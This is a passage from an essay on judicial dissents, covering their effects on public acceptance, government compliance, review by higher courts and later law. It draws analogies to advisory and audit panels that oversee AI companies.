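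Participants in both surveys saw a vote count but no reasons, as if the imaginary panel that voted six to two on erotica had published its vote without the dissent. Naurin's retired worker, by contrast, hears a judge explain angrily why the majority is wrong. Neither survey tested whether hearing such a dissent makes the loss easier to bear or much harder.

They also did not test purely moral questions, which value-setting bodies face more often than courts do. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) includes comments from people who judged everyday conflicts and then learned how an audience had judged them. One person wrote that an almost even split "leaves me a little uncertain either way", while another became certain after seeing that 98 people agreed. Several said that other people's opinions did not sway them at all. A few comments about a lay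 audience can't show how the public would react to an official panel, but they suggest that a split can affect people's confidence in their own view as well as their opinion of whoever decided. Someone who dislikes a rule but is no longer sure that it is wrong may find it easier to live with.

### Bodies that few people know

The Supreme Courts of the United States and Norway are old and prominent. Salamone ran a similar survey about federal appeals courts, which are important but much less visible. The reports described a court as generally liberal or conservative and its vote as unanimous or 2–1. The topics were affirmative action in university admissions, police questioning of suspects, and lawsuits by employees who had been exposed to toxic chemicals but had not fallen ill.

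Neither the vote nor the court's political reputation had a consistent effect. The groups were even smaller than in the Supreme Court survey, at roughly 30 to 55 people, so the survey could detect only effects of around 20 points or more on opponents' acceptance. It can therefore rule out a large effect but not a modest one. The most suggestive gap fit Warren's view, with more than 35% of opponents accepting a unanimous ruling on affirmative action and fewer than 25% accepting a split one. The largest difference between any two of those groups just missed statistical significance.

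Salamone offers several reasons why a split might matter only on the Supreme Court. The public trusts that court more, its rulings are final, and people have at least heard of some of its justices, so they may care when those justices disagree. An AI company's advisory council lacks all three advantages. Few ChatGPT users could name a member of OpenAI's expert council, and the company is free to ignore its advice. If Salamone is right, the public will mostly not react to a split on such a council, and both the hopes and the fears about public acceptance are exaggerated.

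People can be unfamiliar with even an established court. Bentsen told participants that five justices usually decide a case in Norway's Supreme Court, assuming that many did not know this.

People's existing views of the institution and the issue affect acceptance far more than whether the vote was split. Among Norwegians who opposed the asylum ruling, acceptance was almost 50% higher for those with the highest regard for the court than for those with very low regard. Among people who saw no vote, opposing the outcome lowered acceptance by 53% for the asylum ruling and by 68% for the neighbor ruling. A split vote changed acceptance by only 9%.

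A new body has not yet built up public trust, and a split vote is unlikely to make up for that. Bentsen raises the possibility that a court could build trust over many years by publishing dissents, but a single survey cannot test this. Publishing dissents could also reduce trust, if people with no other reason to trust a panel take its first few split votes as a sign that its members don't know what they are doing.

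### How newspapers treat a split

Everyone in an experiment learns the vote from the researcher, but the public depends on journalists, who may not report the decision at all. Salamone studied 5,726 Supreme Court decisions from 1953 to 1995 and found that, with other features of the case held constant, a 5–4 decision had about an 18% chance of making the front page of the *New York Times*, compared with about 10% for a unanimous decision.

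Newspapers also criticized narrow decisions more. Salamone studied editorials from about two dozen American papers between 1994 and 2004 and estimated that a 5–4 decision drew 2.15 editorials on average and an 8–1 decision 1.22. Nearly all of the difference came from editorials attacking the majority. An 8–1 decision drew an estimated one-fifth as many of those as a 5–4 decision, while the number of favorable editorials hardly varied.

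One objection is that important cases both divide judges and interest editors. Salamone tried to allow for this by adjusting for the topic, for whether the court struck down a law or overturned precedent, and for whether the *Times* had covered the oral argument. The last adjustment is sensible because editors don't yet know the vote when they decide whether to cover the argument. But it won't account for everything. For example, a 5–4 majority may attract criticism simply because its reasoning is easier to attack.

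Two cases illustrate the pattern. *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005) let a city take private property, with compensation, and turn it over to private developers. The *Times* had treated the dispute as local news and had not covered the argument, and most legal scholars expected the city to win. The city won 5–4, and the ruling made the front page. Of 23 papers, 15 ran editorials about it, 13 of them critical. The following year, voters in eight states approved limits on such takings. Coverage shrank in *Branch v. Smith* (2003), a dispute over Mississippi's congressional districts. When the court heard the case, the *Times* called it the most political since *Bush v. Gore*. The justices turned out to agree on most of it, and the paper gave the ruling two sentences at the end of an article about something else.

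*Kelo* is a less clear example than it seems, because the ruling would have alarmed many homeowners even if it had been unanimous. Still, the coverage data complicate the survey results. A split may do little to change the opinions of people who hear about a decision, but it may increase how many people hear about it and how much criticism they read. Salamone notes that in minor cases, a large majority makes opponents more accepting of a ruling but also less likely to hear of it.

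When an AI company would prefer to ignore a panel's advice, the panel may benefit from the attention that a public disagreement attracts. But if American editorial writers are a guide, much of that attention will go to the case against the majority.

### Whether governments comply

A court that cannot enforce its rulings needs the public to accept them and the losing party to carry them out. Naurin and the political scientist Øyvind Stiansen studied two courts that struggle to get their rulings carried out, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights and the European Court of Human Rights. Both hear complaints from individuals against their own governments, and both publish dissents.

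The argument starts with the people who press a government to comply, who may be campaign groups, opposition politicians, or sympathetic officials inside the government. Their strongest claim is that the law is on their side. A dissent weakens that claim because opponents can answer that respected judges read the law differently.

Politicians and judges have cited dissents to resist or limit the effect of court rulings. In 2005 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against the United Kingdom in *Hirst*, a case about prisoners' right to vote. During a House of Lords debate on compliance, Lord Scott pointed out that five of the 17 judges had dissented and said that their opinions were "far more convincing". Norwegian opposition politicians resisting a change in the law after *Folgerø*, a case about religious education, stressed that the court had ruled by the smallest possible majority.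 In 2015 one of Italy's highest courts held that Italian judges had to follow only the European Court's settled case law, and it listed dissenting opinions among the signs that a point was not settled.

### The Inter-American Court

When the Inter-American Court finds a violation, it issues separate orders, which may require the government to pay compensation, change a law, prosecute someone or publish the judgment. The court later holds hearings to check whether the government has carried out each one. Naurin and Stiansen examined 1,272 orders from 138 judgments against 21 countries and found that governments had fully complied with 55%.

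Judges had dissented from only 80 of the orders, which came from 11 judgments against six countries. A simple comparison shows no significant relationship between dissent and compliance, because most of the dissents were about orders to pay money, which governments found easiest to obey. Governments fully complied with 71% of orders to pay, compared with 24% of orders to change legislation and 15% of orders that called for prosecutions or action by domestic courts.

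Once Naurin and Stiansen compared orders of the same type, those with a dissent were much less likely to be fully obeyed. In their statistical model, the average predicted chance of full compliance was 0.24 with a dissent and 0.56 without one. The gap persisted when they adjusted for the rights at stake, features of the country, the number of outside groups that had filed briefs, and how hard the government had fought the case.

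A difference of 32 percentage points is very large, and there are good reasons to doubt that dissents caused all of it. The main one is that a ruling may provoke both a dissent and defiance because it offends widely held beliefs in a country. In *Artavia Murillo*, a case against Costa Rica, the dissenting judge disagreed with the majority about whether life begins at conception. Costa Ricans who shared the dissenting judge's view would probably have resisted a unanimous ruling as well.

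The court's procedures make this worse. At the time, a government without a judge of its own nationality on a case could appoint one for it, and these appointees wrote the dissents in eight of ten cases. No judge dissented in cases where the government had admitted responsibility, which accounted for 41% of the orders. The split orders therefore come almost entirely from cases the government had contested, and the model has to estimate the effect of dissent in other cases. The figure also rests on only 11 judgments, so a few unusual cases could change it substantially.

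Naurin and Stiansen calculated that their result would become statistically insignificant if an unmeasured factor had a correlation of just 0.15 with both dissent and compliance, after their adjustments. That is a weak correlation, and plausible candidates include how unpopular a particular order was with the army or the church.

### The European Court

The European data are less dramatic but more reliable. They cover 3,735 judgments up to June 2016, of which governments had carried out 2,474. About 11% had at least one dissent in the government's favor. Because most governments comply eventually, Naurin and Stiansen measured how long compliance took and found a median of about 51 months.

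Governments took about 5 months longer to comply with judgments that had at least one dissent in the government's favor than with comparable judgments that had none. When three of seven judges dissented, the delay was close to 8 months. These estimates control for the country, the kind of action required, the rights violated, the legal importance of the case and other factors.

The panel always includes a judge from the country concerned, who is especially likely to dissent in its favor. When this judge was left out, the delay grew to just over 6 months if at least one other judge dissented and about 11 months if three of the other six did. It should have shrunk if dissents merely reflected the government's own resistance. This is the most persuasive detail in the study, although a case can be controversial enough to divide foreign judges too.

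A better test would use the role of chance in assigning judges to cases. Rotation or lottery decides much of each panel's membership, and some judges dissent more than others, so some governments happen to face a dissent-prone panel. Naurin and Stiansen tried this, but the makeup of the panel predicted dissents too weakly to give a reliable answer.

The comparison could also be biased in the opposite direction. Judges who expect a government to resist may work harder to agree, as Warren did. Some of the hardest cases would then be unanimous, and dissent would look less harmful than it is.

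In a short article for general readers, Naurin says that public disagreement makes compliance worse. In the study itself, Naurin and a coauthor say that they have not proved cause and effect. The more careful version seems right. The European figures make a modest effect plausible, perhaps a delay of some months in a process that takes years, but the Inter-American figure is too fragile to use as an estimate.

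### Why acceptance and compliance can diverge

The surveys suggest that a divided decision does little harm to acceptance and may help it, while the court records suggest that it slows compliance. These findings are compatible because they concern different people. A Norwegian who dislikes an asylum ruling has no part in carrying it out and can only decide whether to accept it. A government that dislikes a ruling can delay, but needs a public reason for doing so. A dissent can reassure the Norwegian that someone made the other side's case, and it can also give the government a reason to cite for delay.

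Survey participants also read only a single sentence about the vote and answered straight away. A government has lawyers who read the whole dissent, and it can keep quoting the best passages for as long as the dispute lasts.

In the Inter-American cases, governments complied less after a dissent, even with an adjustment for cases in which the government had appointed one of the judges. If getting a hearing made losing parties more willing to obey, the effect should have appeared here, because a government whose own appointee published a dissent in its favor could hardly have had a fuller hearing.

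The distinction helps explain *Brown*. Salamone argues that a 5–4 ruling would not have made white Southerners any angrier, because people with such firm views do not respond to the vote. A modern survey about same-sex unions is weak evidence for that claim, but even if it is true, Warren also had to consider the governors, school boards and local judges who would decide whether Black children actually entered white schools. A Supreme Court dissent would have been very useful to any of them who wanted to refuse. Warren may therefore have been right to worry about officials even if he was wrong about the public.

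An AI company that receives a panel's decision is in the position of the officials. If the imaginary panel votes six to two to keep the restriction on erotica, and the company wants to launch an adult mode, it can cite the two dissenters to justify the launch. Meta's responses to its Oversight Board offer some direct evidence on whether companies behave this way. Much depends on whether the dissenters wanted to require less than the majority or more. Naurin and Stiansen did not count the few Inter-American dissents that called for stronger remedies, since a government can't use those as an excuse. Likewise, if the two panel members had dissented because they wanted a stricter rule, the company couldn't use their opinion to justify ignoring the majority.

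## How a dissent alerts a reviewer to an error

A dissent that gives a government an excuse to delay can also help a higher court find mistakes. Appeals courts decide far more cases than higher courts could rehear, so higher courts must choose which ones to review. A judge writes a *whistleblowing dissent* to warn a higher body that a decision may break the rules and deserves review.

Political scientists distinguish two ways to supervise people who make many decisions. An overseer can check decisions directly, which they call a "police patrol", or wait for someone to report a problem, which they call a "fire alarm". The losing party can raise an alarm by appealing, but most losing parties want a different result, so an appeal alone reveals little about whether the decision was wrong. A dissent from a judge who heard the case and had nothing personal at stake is more credible.

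### An invented example

Suppose an audit body makes 200 decisions on whether AI companies kept their safety commitments, and 20 of them are wrong. A senior board has time to recheck 39 of the 200. Members of the audit body dissent from 60% of the wrong decisions and 15% of the right ones.

| | Wrong | Right | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions with a dissent | 12 | 27 | 39 | 31% |
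| Unanimous decisions | 8 | 153 | 161 | 5% |
| All decisions | 20 | 180 | 200 | 10% |

The chance that a decision is wrong is 10% overall, about 31% if a member dissented, and 5% if the decision was unanimous. If the board rechecks the 39 decisions with dissents and recognizes every error in them, it will find 12 of the 20 errors, compared with about four if it rechecks 39 decisions chosen at random.

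Dissents are far from a perfect guide to errors. More than two-thirds of the rechecks will confirm the original decision, and eight errors will go unnoticed because nobody dissented. Dissents help a reviewer find errors only because members dissent four times as often when a decision is wrong as when it is right. If they also dissented from 60% of the right decisions, there would be 120 dissents, and 10% of the decisions that drew one would be wrong, the same share as in a random sample.

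### Why the effort of writing matters

If dissents took no time or goodwill, members might write one whenever they mildly disagreed, and the board would learn little from them. *Speaking Up* (Daughety and Reinganum, 2006) analyzes how these demands make dissents informative. An appeals judge who disagrees can record the vote with a sentence or two, or can write a reasoned dissent that explains how the case fits into the law. The reasoned version takes time and goodwill, so in the model a judge writes one only if it will persuade the Supreme Court to take the case and the Court seems likely enough to reverse.

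The dissenter is also taking a risk. An appeals court's decision binds only the courts in its own region, or *circuit*. If the Supreme Court takes the case and agrees with the majority, the ruling that the dissenter dislikes will apply to the whole country. Let *B* be the value to the dissenter of a reversal, *S* the value of leaving the decision alone, *W* the value of seeing it affirmed nationwide, and *k* the cost of writing. If a reasoned dissent would bring about review, it is worth writing when the chance of reversal, *p*, satisfies

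*p* ≥ (*S* − *W* + *k*) / (*B* − *W*)

For illustration, suppose *B* is 100, *S* is 20, *W* is 0 and *k* is 30. The judge should then write only if the chance of reversal is at least 50%. If *k* rises to 50, the chance must be at least 70%. Someone who sees a reasoned dissent can infer that the judge thought reversal was at least that likely.

Daughety and Reinganum also find that a higher court can get better information by reviewing fewer cases, up to a point. Dissenters have a reason to persuade the court to take a case only if it reviews some appeals but not all of them.

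A dissent can lead to review even when the reviewer thinks the majority was right. A Supreme Court justice who expects to agree with an appeals court's ruling may want to hear the case in order to extend the ruling to the whole country, while the dissenter wants it heard in the hope of a reversal. Daughety and Reinganum call the two "strange bedfellows", and such cases tend to be close calls. The dissent then points the Court to an unsettled question that may be worth its time, but the appeals court's decision was not necessarily wrong.

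A majority opinion can also alert a reviewer to an error. In 1996 Posner wrote an appeals court opinion in *Khan v. State Oil*, a case about a supplier that capped its dealers' prices. He followed a 1968 Supreme Court precedent, as he had to, but argued that it was "unsound when decided". The Supreme Court unanimously overruled the precedent the next year. If an audit panel had to apply a company's value specification but thought part of it was a mistake, it could similarly apply that part and explain its objection.

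### The threat of exposure

In 1998, the legal scholars Frank Cross and Emerson Tiller applied the idea of whistleblowing to judges. They argued that two judges who would like to ignore a Supreme Court precedent may follow it if the third judge on their panel shares the Court's views and could expose them. Daughety and Reinganum report that Cross and Tiller found support for this in decisions of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., that cited one precedent on when judges should defer to government agencies.

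Evidence from one court and one precedent is limited. Nine years later, Kastellec wrote in *Panel Composition and Judicial Compliance on the US Courts of Appeals* that many scholars had speculated about a whistleblower effect but none had systematically found one. In a later study of death penalty cases, *The Interplay of Ideological Diversity, Dissents, and Discretionary Review*, Beim and Kastellec found that ideological diversity on a panel, and with it the potential for dissent, significantly influenced decisions. This offers some support for the idea that the threat of a dissent restrains majorities, but judges on mixed panels may also simply persuade one another.

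Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec show in *Whistleblowing and Compliance in the Judicial Hierarchy* why more frequent dissents can make panels comply less, even if the threat of dissent works. Their model places cases on a single scale, such as how intrusive a police search was. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the higher court would strike down only searches that score above 0.8, but a more liberal panel strikes down every search above 0.4. In the higher court's view, the panel gets every search between 0.4 and 0.8 wrong, and its worst mistakes are those near 0.4.

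A panel member who dissents only from the worst mistakes, those scoring between 0.4 and 0.5, gives the higher court more precise information than one who dissents from every mistake, even though the higher court would agree with both members' dissents. The average search behind the selective member's dissents scores 0.45, which is 0.35 below the higher court's line of 0.8. For the member who dissents from every mistake, the average is 0.6, only 0.2 below the line. The higher court reviews a case when the expected size of the mistake exceeds the burden of review, which varies with how busy the court is. If that burden is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the selective member's dissents lead to review 35% of the time and the frequent dissenter's 20%.

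The panel majority can also work out when a dissent is unlikely to lead to review, and it then has less to fear and follows the higher court less often. In the model, the panel becomes more compliant as a member becomes more willing to dissent, but beyond a certain point it becomes less compliant. When compliance is highest, nobody dissents, because the threat of a dissent is enough to make the majority comply.

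Even a member who shares all of the higher court's preferences and burdens will dissent too often, because the member weighs the benefit of correcting this decision against the effort of writing but ignores the small loss of credibility to other dissents. Judges with a reputation to protect over many years might well consider that loss, but the model covers only one case.

The model also assumes that the law is clear and that a reviewer who opens the case learns all the facts, so nobody gains by raising a false alarm. These assumptions suit an audit body that checks whether a company ran a promised test, but are less suited to a value-setting body, whose members often argue about what the rule should be.

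### Rehearings by full appeals courts

US federal appeals courts offer a good test of these ideas. They assign judges to panels more or less at random. After a panel decides a case, a majority of the circuit's active judges can vote to have the full court rehear it (rehearing *en banc*). This happens to about 1% of published decisions.

In *Signaling and Counter-Signaling in the Judicial Hierarchy*, Beim, Hirsch and Kastellec studied 5,589 panel decisions from 1986 to 2002. They included essentially all of the decisions that a full court had agreed to rehear (792) and a random sample of the rest, weighted to reflect the true proportions. They estimated each judge's ideology from the political positions of the president or home-state senators behind the appointment.

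They then picked out the decisions that a full court had reason to suspect. If a panel is more liberal than the full court and rules liberally, the full court can't tell whether the law required that result or the panel preferred it. A conservative ruling from the same panel doesn't raise that doubt. The most likely whistleblower on each panel was the judge whose views lay furthest in the full court's direction. The table shows their estimates of how often a full court would agree to rehear a suspect decision.

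| Ideological gap between panel majority and full court | Unanimous | With a whistleblowing dissent |
|---|---|---|
| Largest in the data | 5% | 51% |
| Larger than in about three-quarters of cases | 0.7% | 11% |
| None | 0.3% | 4% |

The 51% figure is imprecise, with a margin of error from 28% to 71%. But a dissent made review much more likely at every distance, and the increase was largest where the full court had the most reason to distrust the panel.

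The dissenter's ideology also mattered. The chance of a rehearing was 17% when the dissenter shared the panel majority's ideology and 3% when the two were as far apart as possible. A conservative who objects to a liberal ruling may object to most liberal rulings, but a liberal who objects to one has probably seen something unusual. Beim and colleagues compare this to research on newspaper endorsements, which found that a left-leaning paper influences its readers more when it endorses a Republican.

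In the audit example, suppose one member habitually opposes the majority, dissenting from 90% of the 20 wrong decisions and 60% of the 180 right ones. Of that member's 126 dissents, 18 (14%) concern real errors. Another member usually agrees with the majority, dissenting from only 30% of the wrong decisions and 5% of the right ones. Of that member's 15 dissents, six (40%) concern real errors. A board with little time should read the second member's dissents first, but it should not rely on them alone, because that member misses 14 of the 20 errors.

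The absence of a dissent can also be informative. If a conservative judge joins a liberal ruling, a conservative full court has less reason to rehear the case. Beim and colleagues found this effect, but it was tiny in practice because full courts almost never reheard unanimous decisions anyway.

Beim and colleagues argue that dissents and rehearings don't occur together simply because important cases attract both. They note that courts assign judges to panels at random, so judges of different views should hear similar cases. If the case alone explained the rehearing, who dissented should not matter. They also found that, as their theory predicts, the dissenter's distance from the majority made no difference when the decision was not suspect.

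This answer is incomplete because random assignment evens out the cases that judges hear, but not the cases they dissent from. A judge who usually sides with the majority will dissent only from the most obvious mistakes, which the full court might have noticed anyway, for example from the losing party's petition. The results are still better evidence than a simple comparison of cases with and without dissents. They make it likely that full courts pay attention to dissents, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

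### The Supreme Court's choice of cases

Dissents are also associated with Supreme Court review. Research that Daughety and Reinganum cite found that from 1976 to 1980, the Court was twice as likely to take a case if the appeals judges had split. The later figures from Epstein and colleagues imply that it was more than five times as likely.

Excluding petitions from people who could not afford the fees, the Court granted 9.9% of petitions in the 1970s, 5.9% in the 1980s and 3.8% in the early 1990s. A busy reviewer might rely more on dissents when it takes fewer cases, which would explain the higher ratio. But the two studies may have sampled different kinds of cases, so the comparison is only suggestive.

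The Supreme Court data are also weaker evidence that dissents expose errors. A full appeals court rehears cases largely to correct its panels, while the Supreme Court mostly takes cases to settle the law for the whole country. Its rules list conflict between appeals courts as the first consideration for taking a case. Hard legal questions produce such conflicts and also divide panels, so a dissent may be a sign that the question is important even if the panel answered it correctly. The justices also have other signals, including briefs from interest groups and requests from the solicitor general, who represents the federal government before the Court.

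### The 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons

Judges print a dissent with the decision, and it goes to colleagues who can rehear the case. Other institutions may lack one or both of these arrangements. In October 2002, US intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment, on Iraq's weapons programs. It concluded that Iraq was trying to obtain aluminum tubes for centrifuges, which can enrich uranium for nuclear weapons.

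The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed. Both it and the Department of Energy thought the tubes were for conventional rockets, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures*. The bureau also doubted reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa. The dissenters were right about the tubes. The PBS NewsHour's *Panel Criticizes CIA for Incorrect Iraq Intelligence* (2004) noted that more than a year after the United States invaded Iraq, nobody had found the weapons of mass destruction that the war was meant to remove.

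The estimate was secret, but the CIA published an unclassified version the same month. Fuller versions came out only in July 2003 and June 2004, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents. The war had begun by then, so most Americans had judged the case for it without seeing the full text.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) devotes a chapter to the differences between the secret and public versions. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*, the committee found that the public version left out important dissenting opinions about Iraq's weapons, overstated what the agencies knew about its stockpiles, and in one place contained threatening language that was not in the secret version. The committee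 concluded that removing the agencies' caveats "misrepresented their judgments to the public".

The dissents may be missing partly because the public document did not begin as a summary. Prados points out in *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings* that a draft existed in July 2002, two months before Congress insisted on an estimate. The omission is still hard to excuse, because the CIA published the final version after the agencies had recorded their disagreements.

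Members of Congress could read the dissent in the secret estimate, and the CIA's director had told both Congress and the White House about doubts over the uranium reports. But the Arms Control Association says officials played down the disagreement about the tubes, and that some later reports left out the State Department bureau's dissent. Nobody knows exactly how much the president heard about the dissent. The White House refused to show the committee the president's daily intelligence briefings, so the committee could not fully establish what policymakers had been told.

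Publishing the dissent in October 2002 would have given journalists and voters a specific question to ask about the tubes, though it might not have prevented the war, since many supporters had other reasons for it. A dissent was inconvenient for the people already making the case for war. An audit panel's dissent could be inconvenient in the same way if it goes to AI company executives who want to launch the product.

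The committee handled its own disagreements differently, ending its 511-page report with about 70 pages of additional views from individual senators and groups of senators, including the chairman and vice chairman.

### How to tell whether a dissenter was right

Full appeals courts reversed 68% of the panel decisions that they reheard and decided, but the reversed decisions were not necessarily wrong. Beim and colleagues count failure to follow the full court's preferences as a kind of error, and they recorded a reversal whenever the full court changed a liberal result to a conservative one or the reverse. Without a dissent, a reheard suspect decision had an 82% chance of reversal when the panel was ideologically furthest from the full court and a 56% chance when their views matched. Much of that gap probably reflects disagreement, though distant panels may also make more legal mistakes.

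Whether a later review can show that a panel was wrong depends on the question the panel decided. If an audit panel rules that a company ran a safety test, investigators can check the test records to find out whether the panel was right. But if a value-setting panel votes to keep a restriction on erotica and the company overrules it, the company has only shown that it agrees with the dissenters.

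Hindsight can also make dissents look more reliable than they are. People remember the State Department bureau's dissent because it proved right and the stakes were enormous. In the audit example, a historian who studied only the 20 wrong decisions would find that members had dissented from 12 of them, and might conclude that dissenters are usually right. But 27 of the 39 dissents objected to decisions that were right, and nobody has much reason to write about those. A reviewer deciding how much weight to give the bureau's next dissent would need to count all its earlier ones, including the mistaken ones.

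A dissenter can also be right by luck. The Senate committee observed that a careful analyst can be completely wrong and a careless one completely right. Its staff therefore tried to finish judging the prewar analysis before considering what investigators had found in Iraq after the invasion. Anyone judging whether a dissent was well reasoned could likewise read it alongside the evidence its author had at the time before looking up what happened.

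## How a dissent becomes later law

The US Supreme Court's dissenters have no higher court to alert. Their view can become law only through a new statute, a constitutional amendment, or a decision by the same court, often years later and with different members.

Most dissents never become law, but those that do usually get there in stages. The dissent sets out an alternative rule, lawyers repeat it in later cases, and lower courts use it to read the original ruling narrowly. Eventually a majority adopts it.

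### From Akron to Casey

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court recognized a constitutional right to abortion and judged restrictions on it by *strict scrutiny*, a test that few laws survive. Ten years later, in *City of Akron v. Akron Center for Reproductive Health*, it struck down an Ohio city's abortion rules, including a 24-hour waiting period. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, joined by Justices Byron White and William Rehnquist. She wanted judges to apply strict scrutiny only to laws that placed an *undue burden* on the right. Other restrictions would need only a rational basis, which is much easier to show.

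O'Connor kept using this test in later abortion cases, and by 1990 she often cast the deciding vote. In 1991 the federal appeals court that covers Pennsylvania reviewed that state's abortion law and concluded that O'Connor's test now controlled. The Supreme Court took the case, *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, and in 1992 it also applied the undue burden test and upheld Pennsylvania's 24-hour waiting period, the kind of rule it had struck down in *Akron*.

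England and Clark (2025), in *Minority Will?*, point out that O'Connor's proposal took "nine years (and four retirements)" to succeed. All four retired justices had voted with the *Akron* majority. Two of their replacements, Anthony Kennedy and David Souter, wrote the main *Casey* opinion with O'Connor. White and Rehnquist didn't sign it because by then they wanted to overrule *Roe* altogether. Only three justices fully backed the test in 1992, and it became law because the other six disagreed with it from opposite sides.

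The test also changed between the *Akron* dissent and *Casey*. In the dissent, an undue burden was a reason to apply strict scrutiny, which a law might in principle still pass, but in *Casey* it was enough to make a law unconstitutional.

An adopted dissent does not always improve the law. Many supporters of abortion rights thought the *Casey* test protected too little, many opponents thought it protected too much, and the Court overruled both *Roe* and *Casey* in 2022. Justice Stephen Field's dissents from the 1870s are a clearer example. Field argued that the Constitution protected economic liberties such as the right to pursue a trade. According to *On the Evolution of the Canonical Dissent* (Krishnakumar 2000), lower courts cited these dissents when they struck down business regulations. The Supreme Court later reached much the same position by a different legal argument and struck down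 many economic laws in the name of freedom of contract. It abandoned that doctrine in 1937, and later justices have cited it as a mistake to avoid.

### Reading a ruling narrowly

Justice Potter Stewart's arguments about school prayer took far longer to gain acceptance. He was the only dissenter when the Court ruled against official prayers in New York's public schools in 1962, and again when it ruled against Bible readings in Pennsylvania's in 1963. He thought the ban on establishing a religion was meant to prevent coercion, and that neutrality was unacceptable if it put religion at a disadvantage. England and Clark describe how religious litigants and their allies took up both arguments. The litigants first won cases about religious displays and school funding, and much later began to win school prayer cases. In 2022 the Court sided with a public-school football coach who prayed on the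 field after games, but it did not overrule its 1960s decisions.

Stewart's supporters could make progress without overturning any ruling, because no ruling covers every situation. A lower court with new facts must decide how far a ruling extends, and a dissent can provide reasons to apply the ruling narrowly. Justice William Brennan called this use of a dissent "damage control".

The imaginary panel voted six to two to keep the restriction on erotica. The majority might have cited emotional dependence and the risk to minors. A dissenter could argue that neither concern applies much to a novelist who wants help editing a love scene. The staff who turn the rule into training examples would then have to decide whether it covers the novelist, and they could use the dissent to argue that it doesn't.

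The same flexibility has drawbacks. England and Clark acknowledge that dissents can make the law less clear and help lower-court judges who don't want to follow a ruling, much as they help reluctant governments.

### How often later majorities cite a dissent

The political scientists Rachael Hinkle and Michael Nelson gathered 5,795 Supreme Court dissents from 1937 to 2014. Of these, 923, or about 16%, received at least one citation without criticism in a later majority opinion, according to SCOTUSblog's *Academic highlight* (2018). The final share will be somewhat higher, since future majorities may cite the more recent dissents.

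Citing a dissent is much weaker than adopting it. A majority can borrow a phrase from a dissent and still reach a result the dissenter would have opposed. In 1950, for example, the Court upheld a law that made union officers swear they were not Communists, and its opinion cited Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes's dissent in *Abrams v. United States* (1919), a famous defense of free speech for political radicals. Even a single neutral mention counts toward the 16%, so the share of dissents that majorities have adopted is probably much lower.

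Citation counts can also miss dissents whose positions became law through constitutional amendment. Two justices dissented from *Dred Scott* (1857), which held that Black Americans could not be citizens, and the Fourteenth Amendment reversed the decision before any later majority could adopt their view. In 1895 the Court struck down a federal income tax over a dissent by Justice John Marshall Harlan. The Sixteenth Amendment later authorized such a tax, and Krishnakumar found that later justices had almost never cited Harlan's opinion.

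Memorable writing seems to help a dissent become later law. Hinkle and Nelson reported in *How to Lose Cases and Influence People* (2017) that later majorities more often cited dissents with more negative emotion and more distinctive words. They defined distinctive words as those rare in legal writing, such as "umbrella" and "rainstorm". O'Connor's *Akron* dissent had 55 negative emotional words and 126 distinctive ones, compared with averages of 27 and 31. Those are totals, so part of the difference may reflect the opinion's length. According to SCOTUSblog, neither positive emotion nor ending with a curt "I dissent" instead of "I respectfully dissent" had a significant effect.

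The quality of a dissent also appears to matter. *The Evolution of Dissent in the United States Supreme Court* (Smelcer, 2015) measured quality by clarity and use of legal citations, and found that later Courts were more likely to cite and discuss the better dissents. *When Dissents Matter*, by Corley, Steigerwalt and Ward, used the justices' private papers to study how majorities respond to dissents. It concludes that majorities engage with dissents that particularly threaten their own opinions, and that careful, thoughtful arguments can persuade them.

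Another possible explanation for these findings is that justices write their clearest and angriest dissents in the cases they care about most, and later Courts are more likely to return to those issues anyway. Statistical adjustments can reduce this problem but probably can't remove it. The result about emotion is also a little discouraging for a body that hopes to improve its rules, since an angry dissent may be easier to remember without being more likely to be right.

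### A model of writing for later readers

Most earlier models of bargaining among justices predict few or no dissents, because a dissenter has already lost and gains only self-expression by writing. England and Clark assume instead that later courts sometimes follow the dissent. Their model has three justices: a majority author on one side, a potential dissenter on the other, and a swing justice in the middle.

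Each opinion has a position, *p*, on a scale from −1 to 1, and a quality, *q*, from 0 to 1. When later courts apply the opinion, their results average out at *p*, and higher quality makes the results more predictable. A justice whose preferred position is *j* values an opinion at

−(*j* − *p*)² − (1 − *q*)

Justices dislike opinions that are vague or far from their own views. Writing an opinion of quality *q* reduces its author's utility by *cq*², where *c* is at least 1.

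The majority author drafts an opinion first. The potential dissenter then joins it or writes a separate one, choosing what position to take and how much effort to put in. The swing justice then endorses one of the opinions or refuses. A refusal leaves the court without a majority opinion, which hurts everyone.

In the first version of the model, later courts follow the dissent with a fixed probability, π, which is below one half. A dissenter who has no hope of winning the swing vote has no reason to compromise, so the dissent takes the position the dissenter prefers. Its quality is π/2*c*, so dissents are better when later courts are more likely to follow them and worse when the cost, *c*, is higher.

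The expected attention also changes the majority's text. In an example with invented numbers, the swing justice is at 0, the dissenter is at −0.8, *c* is 1, the majority opinion has a quality of 0.1, and a court without a majority opinion is worth −1.2 to the swing justice. The table shows how far from the middle the majority author can go before the swing justice refuses to sign.

| Chance that later courts follow the dissent | Quality of the dissent | Majority's furthest position |
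|---|---|---|
| No dissent | – | 0.55 |
| 20% | 0.1 | 0.46 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.37 |

The swing justice expects some later courts to follow a dissent that is even further from the middle than the majority opinion. In the example, quality is fixed, so the majority author can only keep the swing justice's vote by moving toward the middle. In the full model, the author does this partly by moving and partly by writing a better opinion. A dissent that no later court adopts may therefore still have moderated the ruling it attacked, and citation counts would not show this effect.

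In the second version, a better dissent attracts more attention, and the chance that later courts follow it is half its quality. A majority that goes further provokes a better dissent. For example, with the dissenter at −0.8, *c* at 1 and a majority opinion of quality 0.2, a majority position of 0.2 leads to a dissent with a quality of 0.4 and a 20% chance of being followed. If the majority moves to 0.4, the dissent's quality rises to 0.62 and its chance of being followed to 31%.

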